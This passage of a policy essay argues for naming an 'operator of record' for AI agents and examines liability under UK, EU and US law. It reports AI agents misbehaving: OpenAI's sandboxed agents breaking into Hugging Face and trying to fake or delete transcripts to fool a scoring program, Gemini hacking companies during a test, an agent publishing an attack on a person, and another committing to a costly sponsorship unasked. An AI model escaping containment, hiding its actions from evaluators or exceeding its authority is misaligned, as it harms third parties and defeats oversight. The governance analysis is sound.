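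Finally, the duties are worth most where damage is hard to undo, because the victim then needs someone to pay for it and evidence of what happened. They are worth less when an agent resets the wrong password, since someone can reset it again. Together, these premises favour applying the duties to agents that can take serious actions that are hard to reverse. Matias and Zhang similarly argue that thresholds based on computing power cannot account for agents and that autonomy, deployment context and tool use would be better criteria.

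The threshold depends on what an agent is able to do, which is easier for operators to know than what it will do. Interface stresses that agents choose their own route to a goal, which makes many harms hard to foresee. The hotel chain could have known that its agent had no payment limit, even though it could not have predicted an order for 57,600 towels.

This reply is weaker for an agent with a browser, because nobody could list all its possible actions. It would be sensible to treat such an agent as high-impact by default unless its operator has blocked the serious actions, for example by withholding access to payment accounts or providing only a card with a low limit. Stein suggests requiring human authentication for actions such as large transfers and legal registrations, which would serve the same purpose.

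The reply fails if the agent can get around its limits. OpenAI's agents were sandboxed, which put them at the safe end of IMDA's scale, but they still broke into Hugging Face. A threshold based only on granted permissions would have missed them. To catch them, it would have to count what an agent could reach if its containment failed, at least when the agent is good at hacking and its developer has turned off safeguards. Few people outside the large developers could judge that, so a threshold based on the developer works better for tests of this kind.

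The other main objection is the cost to smaller firms. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a revenue test does that directly. A threshold based on actions would apply to the plumbing firm as well as to a bank, which already has compliance staff. Interface reports that some scholars also worry stricter liability could deter smaller firms, but adds that the evidence is inconclusive and that liability might also encourage work on safety.

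A full exemption for small firms would leave some victims with no named operator to contact, even though a supplier cheated by a plumbing firm's agent loses as much money as one cheated by a bank's. Many small firms could also stay below the threshold by restricting their agents. The plumbing firm, for example, might let its agent prepare payments and have the owner approve them each evening, which would take a few minutes a day.

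A start-up that sells automatic payments does not have that option, and the fixed cost of a reliable log would weigh more on it than on a bank. The law could exempt it from the periodic risk assessments that large companies must file but still require a named operator, a log of payments and a report when something goes wrong. Matias and Zhang also want shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper. SB 53's exemption may not be permanent, since the legislature wrote in the same law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

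## Who should be named as the operator of record

A rule that covers the plumbing firm's agent also has to specify whose name goes on file. Requiring the operator's name would be ambiguous, because people already use "operator" for at least five different parties. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and two security agencies, treats the operator as the party that sets an agent's limits, since it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator imposed.

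For Chocron and colleagues, the operator is the holder of the model account. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses "operator" for the businesses and developers that build on Claude. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about agents that work inside a user's online accounts, calls the agents themselves "account-level operators". The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition of the four, which covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors.

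In the towel example, the operator would be the hotel chain under the US guidance, the software vendor in the second and third senses, and the purchasing agent in the fourth. Under the AI Act, both the vendor and the chain would be operators. The linen mill needs one party that will answer its calls. If a law required only that "the operator" register, each company could claim that another was the operator.

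### Four conditions

A workable definition of the operator of record is the one party that can set an agent's task, limit its permissions, see its log and stop it. That party is formally named before the agent acts.

Whoever sets the task has the first chance to notice that it is a bad idea. Permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. Without access to the log, the named party could only pass an outsider's questions on to someone else. While the agent MJ Rathbun was still publishing, Shambaugh most urgently needed someone with the power to stop it.

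The conditions concern what a party can do, whether or not it does so. A hotel chain that can read the log but never opens it still meets the third condition, since otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by not looking. A company can also meet a condition through its staff or a contract.

After the attack on Shambaugh, Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care specialist and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, proposed something similar in *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (Undark, 2026). He wants every agent to have an "authority envelope" that fixes what it may do, to whom and with what data. For email, the envelope would list the permitted kinds of message, recipients and purposes, because permission to "use email" is too vague. It would also state when the agent must stop or consult its owner. He would also give the owner an absolute right to pause or disable the agent, and require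 an "answerability chain" from each action back to the person who authorised it.

If no party meets all four conditions, the agent should not start until a contract gives one party the missing powers. The test is therefore useful before anything goes wrong, while the parties can still easily change the arrangement.

### The purchasing agent

The table applies the conditions to the candidates in the towel example.

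| Candidate | Sets the task | Limits permissions | Sees the log | Stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No | No | Only text entering and leaving the model | Only by cutting off the vendor |
| Agent vendor | No | Default limits only | Yes, as far as its software keeps one | Yes |
| Hotel chain | Yes | Yes | Only if the vendor gives it access | Yes |
| Employee | Yes, on the chain's behalf | No | No, only a summary | Perhaps |

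The developer is the weakest candidate. It could shut the agent down only by cutting off the vendor's account, which would also stop the agents of the vendor's other customers. The vendor is a stronger candidate, but it would have to judge whether each customer's orders made sense, and it has no way of knowing how many towels a hotel needs. If the vendor sold a finished purchasing service and the hotel chain only sent in a list of what it wanted, the vendor would be a better choice than the chain.

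The employee typed the instruction but could not set a payment limit. Under a rule of thumb in IMDA's framework, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so most employees could grant only a small part of the authority a purchasing agent needs.

That leaves the hotel chain, which lacks only the log. IMDA advises companies that use another firm's agent to ask for features such as records of tool calls and an identity token for each agent. If the supplier cannot provide them, the company should consider a different supplier or a narrower use. The chain should therefore have obtained access to the vendor's log before the agent placed its first order. Under the framework, organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do, even when other firms supply most of the parts.

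The EU's AI Act divides the work similarly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Here the vendor is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Buying towels is not on the EU's high-risk list, but a deployer that could carry out these duties would nearly meet the four conditions.

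Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. If the hotel chain started using its purchasing agent to screen job applicants, it would take over the provider's duties from the vendor, which would generally still have to cooperate. A rule on operators of record should copy this, or a company could avoid the role through the wording of its contracts.

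The Act is less useful as a model in two other respects. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, which may well rule out MJ Rathbun's operator. It also divides duties between provider and deployer without specifying which of them should answer to outsiders.

### How the UK divides responsibility for driverless cars

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes this division more neatly. It requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, named in a public register. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally.

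For journeys with no human in charge, the Act allows ministers to license a separate operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explains that the two can be the same organisation or split the responsibilities, for example between a vehicle manufacturer and a software developer.

The self-driving entity resembles an agent's vendor or developer, and the licensed operator resembles its operator of record. If a driverless taxi stops across a tram line, the operator has to deal with it, even if a software fault caused it. The same arrangement for agents would give the linen mill one party to call, and the vendor would still be responsible for its product.

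The Act is also meant to ensure that both parties are of good repute, in good financial standing and competent. This addresses an obvious way around the four conditions, which is to set up an empty company, give it control of the agent on paper and name it as the operator.

A government can approve a type of car and expect it to stay much the same for years. An agent changes whenever someone connects a new tool, and there are far too many agents for officials to examine each one. A duty to name an operator would be much lighter than a licence, and should probably stay that way. The UK also had no experience of operator licensing to share when the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, because the licensing provisions were not yet in force.

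### Rented, tested, hired and ownerless agents

A small museum rents a research agent for three hours to email possible lenders for an exhibition. The museum writes the task, but the rental firm decides which tools the agent has, keeps its log and can switch it off, so the firm should be the operator. If the firm gives the museum a control panel with all of these powers, the museum is more like someone driving a hire car than a passenger in a taxi, and it should be the operator for those three hours.

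The contract should state which applies and record the time of any handover. After the rental ended, the museum would still have to answer for its three hours. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes this approach to official demands for information. It treats a company that has left the scheme as if it were still in it when the demand concerns events from its time there.

When Gemini broke into three companies during a test, Irregular, an outside laboratory, had set the task and was running the test environment. It presumably could also read the log and end the test. On these facts, Irregular was the operator. NIST, NSA and CISA address their guidance to organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them.

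Google knew more about what its model could do, which is a good reason for developers to have duties of their own when they send a model out for testing, such as warning the laboratory about the model's hacking ability. But Google would have been a poor choice to supervise an environment that another company had built. A duty to name one operator would have forced Google and Irregular to discuss, before the test began, who would watch the agent.

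The guidance also recommends written instructions that clearly state a task's scope and limits, and a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. Without that channel, having a named operator would help the three companies little.

**Hired from another firm.** Suppose the purchasing agent hires a customs agent from a freight broker to clear the towels through a port. The hotel chain can choose whether to allow this and what information to pass on, but it cannot see the customs agent's log or change its permissions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes more generally how no single organisation can control the whole system when several deploy agents in a shared environment.

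The broker should therefore be the operator of the customs agent, and the chain should remain the operator of the purchasing agent. If the purchasing agent gives the wrong number of towels, the chain is responsible for the mistake, and the broker's log should show what information its agent received. The two sub-agents that collect quotes and check delivery dates don't need their own operator, because they run inside the vendor's software on the chain's behalf.

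IMDA recommends that an agent's authority generally not be transferable, and that each agent's identity be traceable to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Tracing an agent to its supervising agent is fine for internal tracking, but the trail has to continue until it reaches a person or company. Otherwise, a long enough chain of agents could leave nobody accountable for the last one. Agents in the chain could also be blocked from hiring any agent that has no named operator.

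An agent can be left without an owner. Suppose a retired teacher runs an agent that edits a local history website and pays its bills. She dies, and the agent keeps running because her bank card is valid for another two years. Her executor could stop it, but may not know it exists. A liquidator may have the same difficulty when a company dissolves.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a responsible entity at all times, so ministers can suspend a vehicle's authorisation when there is none. Its schedules include a "backstop procedure" for when that entity is defunct. A rule for agents could make each registration expire unless the operator renewed it, say every 90 days. If a registration expired, the company hosting the agent would pause the agent. IMDA similarly suggests denying an agent's actions by default when its human supervisors are unreachable.

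Automatic expiry could stop a hospital's scheduling agent because someone missed an email. A second contact and a few warnings would make that unlikely. Expiry would be less effective against an agent on the teacher's own computer because there is no host to pause it, although her bank could still stop the payments.

### A company or a person

The operator of record in the towel example could be the hotel chain itself or its head of purchasing. Schiavi would insist on a person, not "the team". His "human-of-record" is a publicly named individual who authorised the agent's envelope and remains answerable even if the agent acts outside it. He worries about "responsibility laundering", in which people excuse themselves by blaming the bot. The *API Liability Framework*, a policy proposal with no named author, would also require every automated action to be traceable to a specific human. Depending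 on the context, that could be a developer, whoever set the system up or an executive who approved its use.

For the linen mill, a company is more useful than an individual as the operator of record. It remains after the head of purchasing changes jobs, it usually has more money, and it can sign the contract that secures access to the log. But a company can spread a decision among so many people that none of them feels responsible.

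That was a common complaint about British banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", a line reproduced in PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). (The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.)

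Britain's regime for senior bank managers began in March 2016. A bank's most senior managers need regulatory approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities that they must take reasonable steps to meet. The bank also keeps a map of its management structure. One defined role covers internal operations and technology, so a British bank that adopts agents already has an obvious person to put in charge of them. The bank and its board remain responsible as well, and most of those the Prudential Regulation Authority consulted thought that this complemented the managers' individual responsibility.

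It is harder to establish whether naming individuals changed their conduct. In the PRA's evaluation, 94% of the senior managers surveyed and about 95% of the firms reported better behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of some 1,500 financial institutions. The bigger weakness is that managers were describing their own behaviour to the regulator that supervises them. Larger or more frequent pay adjustments after something went wrong would have been more persuasive evidence than survey answers, but the evaluation found no clear sign that the regime had led to them.

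Other studies suggest a real but limited effect. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that the trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and found a tangible change in their attitudes to risk, but less evidence of change among other staff. Managers interviewed for a study described by Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reported more conscientious decisions and clearer records. Some also reported that managers consulted lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves.

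Fear of punishment may matter less than expected. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) concludes that the lack of enforcement appears to matter little except as a signal. None of this work can show what the same banks would have done without the regime, which arrived alongside new pay rules and other reforms. But it does make it plausible that named managers pay closer attention and write more down, and for AI agents the additional written records would be valuable in themselves.

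### An experiment with a safety lead

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving one member of a team responsibility for safety, although every member was an AI agent. It compared single agents with teams of nine: a project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

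The teams generally sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for the two weakest. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts of the program, and were less likely to test the whole program or fix a danger they found.

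In one version, the project manager made a single coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. Averaged across the models, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. About three-quarters of the gain came from testing more, discovering harm more often and trying more often to fix it. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible did not reliably close the gap, even though they too were told to fix problems in any part of the program. This suggests it matters whether responsibility belongs to one agent or is shared.

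The safety lead worked unevenly on two of the five models and helped only inconsistently in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager.

This is only weak evidence about people. Naming a banker mainly puts their salary, reputation and career at stake, and a safety lead in the experiment has none of these to protect. The safety lead also works inside the team and is told to check the result, whereas a human operator of record may be in another building and never look at the agent. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so the result may not hold even for other companies' agents. The result does fit older research on human bystanders, which inspired the study and found that people are slower to help when others are present.

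### Naming both

The best arrangement for a company is to name the company publicly and give the regulator the name of one senior person inside it. The linen mill needs a quick answer from someone with authority, but it does not need the name of the head of purchasing. Publishing that name could expose an employee to harassment over something an agent did. Schiavi would fairly object that an unpublished name is easier to forget, but the regulator could check that the person exists and has the powers the company claims. A sole trader or hobbyist is both the operator and the named person, and the case for keeping the name from the public is stronger there.

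The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* offers a careful model for the individual's role. Ministers may require a company to nominate someone responsible for the information it gives them, but only with that person's consent. If the company gives false information or withholds it, the nominated person also commits the offence, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. They are not automatically guilty of whatever the car does. For agents, the equivalent would be a person who vouches for the log and any incident report, which is a fairer burden than personal responsibility for every tool action.

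The individual still needs real power over the agent. At PwC Singapore, one of the companies described in IMDA's framework, a "use case owner" is accountable for the responsible use of an agent system that drafts internal reports. A separate team builds and monitors the system, and specialists review the drafts. The use case owner would be the obvious person to name if they can order the team that monitors the system to switch it off. In the hotel chain, naming a junior buyer who cannot lower the payment limit or stop the agent would mostly give the chain someone to blame.

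## What the named operator answers for

If the hotel chain is the operator of record for its purchasing agent, the linen mill knows whom to call about the 57,600 towels. Naming the chain as operator does not establish whether it owes the mill an explanation, compensation, or only a reply.

### Four meanings of "answerable"

An operator can be answerable in four senses. It may have a duty to answer questions, which for the chain means replying to the mill and using the agent's log to explain the order. It may have a duty to take care, for example by setting a payment limit before the agent starts. It may be liable to pay for the damage. And it may be guilty of a crime, which brings public condemnation and punishment.

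A law can impose the duty to answer questions without the other three. In Britain, the registered keeper of a car caught speeding must tell the police who was driving. Refusing is an offence, but a keeper who names another driver is not guilty of speeding. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical incidents, but *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that the law does not settle how users and developers should share responsibility when an agent causes harm.

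Operators are easier to persuade to register if the duty to keep records and answer questions is separate from the duty to pay for harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that people who make or use AI agents risk liability by doing so, and would therefore prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace. They would prefer this even more if registering meant promising to pay for everything an agent did. A plumbing firm that uses an agent has less reason to hide its connection to that agent if registering commits it only to keeping a log and answering questions, while courts decide later who pays. The drawback is that a victim could get a full explanation of what happened but no compensation.

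### Paying for what an agent did

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in a lawsuit over harm that the AI caused it autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code (2025), effective from 1 January 2026.

The hotel chain, the vendor and the developer therefore could not avoid liability just by blaming the agent. The chain could still argue that it could not have foreseen the confusion over dozens, or that the vendor's software was at fault, because the law preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the blame. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, stress that the law does not create strict liability, under which a defendant pays however careful it was. The mill would probably have to show that someone had been careless.

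A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in February 2024, without a special statute. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* recounts that Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's staff said they could not. Moffatt claimed $880.

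Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*.

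*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a limited precedent. Lee and colleagues note that it does not bind American courts and was a straightforward dispute about misleading a consumer. There is little doubt about whom a chatbot on an airline's own website represents. The towel order is a harder case because it involved two sub-agents and a vendor's software.

The mill might instead argue that it has a binding contract for 57,600 towels. The US E-SIGN Act, a 2000 law on electronic signatures, already covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person's review at the time. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a contract made by such a program can be valid as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts have to decide when an action meets that condition.

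They can borrow from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others and calls the party they act for the principal. Actual authority is what the principal has expressly or implicitly allowed, and apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the principal has allowed, based on the principal's words or conduct. The chain never allowed anyone to buy 57,600 towels. But it let the agent place orders in its name and pay without a limit, so the mill has a fair argument from apparent authority. The argument would be weaker if the mill knew that the chain had only a few small hotels.

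Yao describes a real mistake of this kind. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the plan Heyneman shared with the agent included a large sponsorship or the agent chose it without asking him.

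*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on agency law without claiming that it already applies to AI. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a principal is liable for wrongs that an agent commits within its authority. A principal is also liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or controlling the agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, the chain could be liable for setting no payment limit, even though it never authorised the order.

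Kolt acknowledges that copying agency law too closely would create problems. A principal's liability often depends on how much control it has over its agent, so an operator might avoid liability by controlling its agent less. Liability also generally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

Yao would move more of the burden to developers. When an agent drifts from its task without checking with the user, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a personal errand for which the employer is not liable, and would hold the developer strictly liable under product liability law. This is fair to a careful user, but liability then depends heavily on where the task ended, which Heyneman's instructions left unclear.

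### When nobody meant to break in

An agent can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though nobody intended it. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. It has been public since 21 July that the agents were OpenAI's, but naming the operator does not supply the intent the law requires.

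Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a possible way around the problem in *AI Gone Rogue*. One clause of the Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and as a result "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless because it had turned off safeguards, set its models to exploit software and left them an indirect link to the internet. But the clause applies recklessness only to the damage and still requires the access to be intentional, so the argument does not solve the problem.

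Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court in 1991 upheld Morris's conviction over a self-replicating program that had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The comparison is imperfect because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI put its agents in a sandbox to keep them out.

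When Cohen and colleagues wrote on 3 August, no court had applied the Act to a frontier AI model. The next day, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a related question. It lifted an order Amazon had won barring Perplexity, an AI company, from operating its browser agent on Amazon's site, where the agent shopped for Perplexity's users. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that the court reasoned that the agent is "a tool, not a person" capable of accessing a computer, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help.

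Wu explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the ruling on Perplexity's agent depended on the agent running on the user's own machine. The court left open whether a company with more control over an agent might itself be accessing a site. Wu thinks courts should ask whom the agent was acting for and look for intent in the person who sent it.

This reasoning makes a prosecution over the Hugging Face intrusion look harder. If the agents were tools, only OpenAI could count as having accessed the servers, and its staff had not told the agents to do that. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system capable of serious cyber harm.

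The gap extends to some civil claims, because the CFAA allows victims to sue only over a violation of the Act. A victim could still sue for negligence, which does not require intent.

Slabe (2026) proposes a new corporate offence in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed the system, even if only for internal use, but would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe adapts this from a UK offence under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

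Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties, while a criminal court can condemn a company, have a model withdrawn and order supervised reforms. The injured party may also choose not to sue. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI and instead formed a partnership with it to repair the damage. Slabe considers this rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, but it meant no court examined OpenAI's precautions.

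The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis instead proposes treating a company's AI like an employee, whose acts count as the company's own. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. Courts would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which may be difficult to prove.

Making a defendant prove its innocence is a serious step in criminal law, but it is easier to defend here than usual because the company holds nearly all the evidence about its safeguards. The offence Slabe proposes is also narrow, covering only companies that both develop and deploy a system. It would apply to OpenAI but probably not to the hotel chain or MJ Rathbun's operator. That limit seems about right, since few ordinary operators could cause comparable harm unless the developer's model behaved in ways they could not have tested.

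### Whether naming an operator improves care

The economic argument for naming an operator is that the operator can prevent harm and will invest in doing so because it expects to pay otherwise. Suppose the hotel chain's agent has a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that costs someone else $200,000, an expected loss of $2,000 a year. A payment limit would prevent the mistake and cost the chain $500 a year in delays and staff time.

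The limit is clearly worthwhile overall. But if victims get the operator to pay only one time in ten, the chain expects to save just $200 by adopting it. If naming operators raised that rate to one in two, the expected saving would be $1,000, enough to cover the limit's cost.

Kolt's doubts about monitoring suggest that the operator may not always be able to prevent harm. AI agents can work too fast for people to follow, take actions that nobody would predict, and do work whose quality is hard to judge, such as running an online shop. Kolt quotes three legal scholars who say it is circular to have humans monitor systems "designed to improve on human performance". The agents that attacked Hugging Face took thousands of actions in under two days, too many for any employee to approve each one. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways, and people might trust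 them too much.

A payment limit works however fast the agent acts, and the operator can set one without understanding the agent's reasoning. Harm is harder to prevent when it comes from an action the agent needs for its job. MJ Rathbun's operator had given it broad freedom to blog, and the attack on Shambaugh was a blog post. Only someone reading the post before publication could have stopped it, and people use agents in large part to avoid that kind of work.

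Being named on a register also doesn't guarantee that an operator will expect to pay. Few people would pursue a claim against an airline for $812.02. Arbel and colleagues add that the human behind an agent may be dead, outside the court's jurisdiction or unable to pay. A hobbyist with $3,000 in savings has little more to fear from a judgment for $200,000 than from one for $20,000. Operators might also expect courts to excuse an agent's stranger mistakes as unforeseeable.

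On investment in prevention, Kolt's doubts about incentives concern the AI agent rather than its owner. Bonuses and fines influence human agents because people care about money, which an AI agent may not. Kolt adds that an AI agent's failures often come from incompetence rather than disloyalty; the purchasing agent, for example, was trying to buy the right number of towels. But the hotel chain does care about money, and Kolt expects liability to make those who develop and operate agents more cautious. The incentive has to influence the chain's decisions, such as which agent it buys and what permissions it grants.

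Some of the investment may go into paperwork. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards, including who approved it, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Such records would help an investigator, but a company could write a thorough analysis and still run the same dangerous test. Liability could also discourage useful products. Kolt worries that if the law expected more care from agents built for a particular field, rich developers might stop making them and leave the work to less safe firms.

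Naming an operator should therefore prevent harm best when the operator is a solvent company and when a simple limit can block the harm, as with excessive payments. It would do much less to stop a hobbyist's agent from defaming someone.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the system by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots misunderstood what the plane was doing. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

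A rule on operators of record could create many more such people. Suppose a clerk has to approve 400 of an agent's payments in an eight-hour day, with 72 seconds for each and only the agent's own summary to go by. If a fraudulent invoice gets through, the log will show that the clerk approved it. The decision to give one clerk 400 payments a day will be harder to find. Investigators who have a name from the start may not look for it, and the company has little reason to help them.

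Small companies can be crumple zones too. The plumbing firm cannot examine the model behind its agent or negotiate with the vendor, so it accepts the product's limits and logs. It might still meet all four conditions for an operator of record on paper. The vendor and developer could then refer every complaint to the firm, even though they know far more about how the agent fails. Kolt cites research suggesting that companies may deliberately spread responsibility along AI supply chains. If a rule named one party and excused the rest, the excused companies could avoid responsibility without having to spread it.

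The best reply is to make duties match powers. Kolt would divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. The plumbing firm should answer for not setting a payment limit, which it could have done, but not for a flaw in the model that nobody told it about. An approval that a clerk has 72 seconds to give should count as very weak evidence of control. But Kolt's two criteria can conflict, because the party with the most money may not be the one that could have prevented the harm.

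The developer and vendor should also remain liable for defects in what they supply. AB 316 already bars them from using the AI's autonomy as a defense. If a bug in the vendor's software caused the sub-agent to leave out the detail about dozens, the mill should be able to sue the vendor, no matter who is registered as the operator.

Finally, an operator that pays a victim should be able to recover money from others who share the fault. Tort law already has ways to do this, as Yao notes. Say the mill lost $90,000 and a court finds the hotel chain 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. Under joint and several liability, the mill could collect the full amount from the hotel chain, which could then claim $36,000 from the vendor. The mill would not have to work out who built which part of the agent. The hotel chain is better placed to do that because it has a contract with the vendor and access to the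 log. But the vendor's standard terms might exclude such a claim, so a law would need to limit those exclusions, at least for small customers.

These replies protect companies better than individuals, because a clerk who loses a career cannot recover that loss from a software vendor. This is another reason to limit the named individual's duty to vouching for the log and any report, and to leave payment to the company.

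### Holding the agent itself to account

Arbel and colleagues argue that making humans answerable is not enough, however fairly the law does it. They imagine a Walmart employee who commits mass murder. Walmart should be liable if it encouraged the employee or could easily have prevented the crime, but a legal system that could punish only Walmart would be perverse, because the employee knows the plan and can choose not to carry it out. An AI agent may likewise pursue goals that its owner neither chose nor could detect, and monitoring every decision it makes could cost more than the agent is worth.

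They want the law to act on agents directly, for example by confiscating their assets. This requires what they call "thick" identity, which distinguishes agents by their goals, whereas "thin" identity only links an agent's actions to a human. In their opening story, a household assistant tries to speed up the internet connection, makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. The house ends up on a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI visits, some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the seventeen copies should count as one agent or many.

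Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its official actions would need a secure digital certificate, and its owners would have to be identifiable. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those running an A-corp would have reason to avoid fines and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so legal penalties could deter it.

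This partly answers Kolt, because an agent can need money without valuing it for its own sake. But no fine would have deterred the purchasing agent, which believed its order was correct. Agents that risk losing their resources might also try to hide what they have done. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents expected the scoring program to reject flags obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fake or delete their transcripts.

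Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that contains a version of this idea. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the same three scholars, the bill would create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. These companies would answer with their assets for any harm the agents caused. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems.

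Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosure of owners and revocable credentials would keep them under control. They admit that the Argentine bill omits these safeguards, so a victim might not be able to tell which company's agents caused the harm.

A new kind of legal person may not be necessary for AI agents. Lee and colleagues summarise a white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that courts already attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds. Courts could similarly attribute an AI agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it, rather than to the agent itself.

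An A-corp could also have nobody who meets the four conditions for an operator of record. Its AI managers would set tasks and permissions, and its human owners might be little more than shareholders. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have averted the harm, but an owner who never checks what the A-corp does may have a good excuse. Someone could put $1,000 into an A-corp, let it cause $200,000 of damage and lose only the $1,000. To prevent this, the law could require each A-corp to hold enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do, and to have at least one human with access to the log and the power to stop its agents. That human would be the natural choice for operator of record.

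## How an agent is linked to its operator

An agent's action has what Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity when an authorised party can find out which human or company was behind it, even if nobody can tell how many agents took part or what each was trying to do. If a hotel chain's agent orders towels from a linen mill, for example, the mill can call the chain about them only if something connects the order to the chain. Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the Know Your Customer rules that make banks tie transactions to identifiable people.

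### Why names, addresses and logins are not enough

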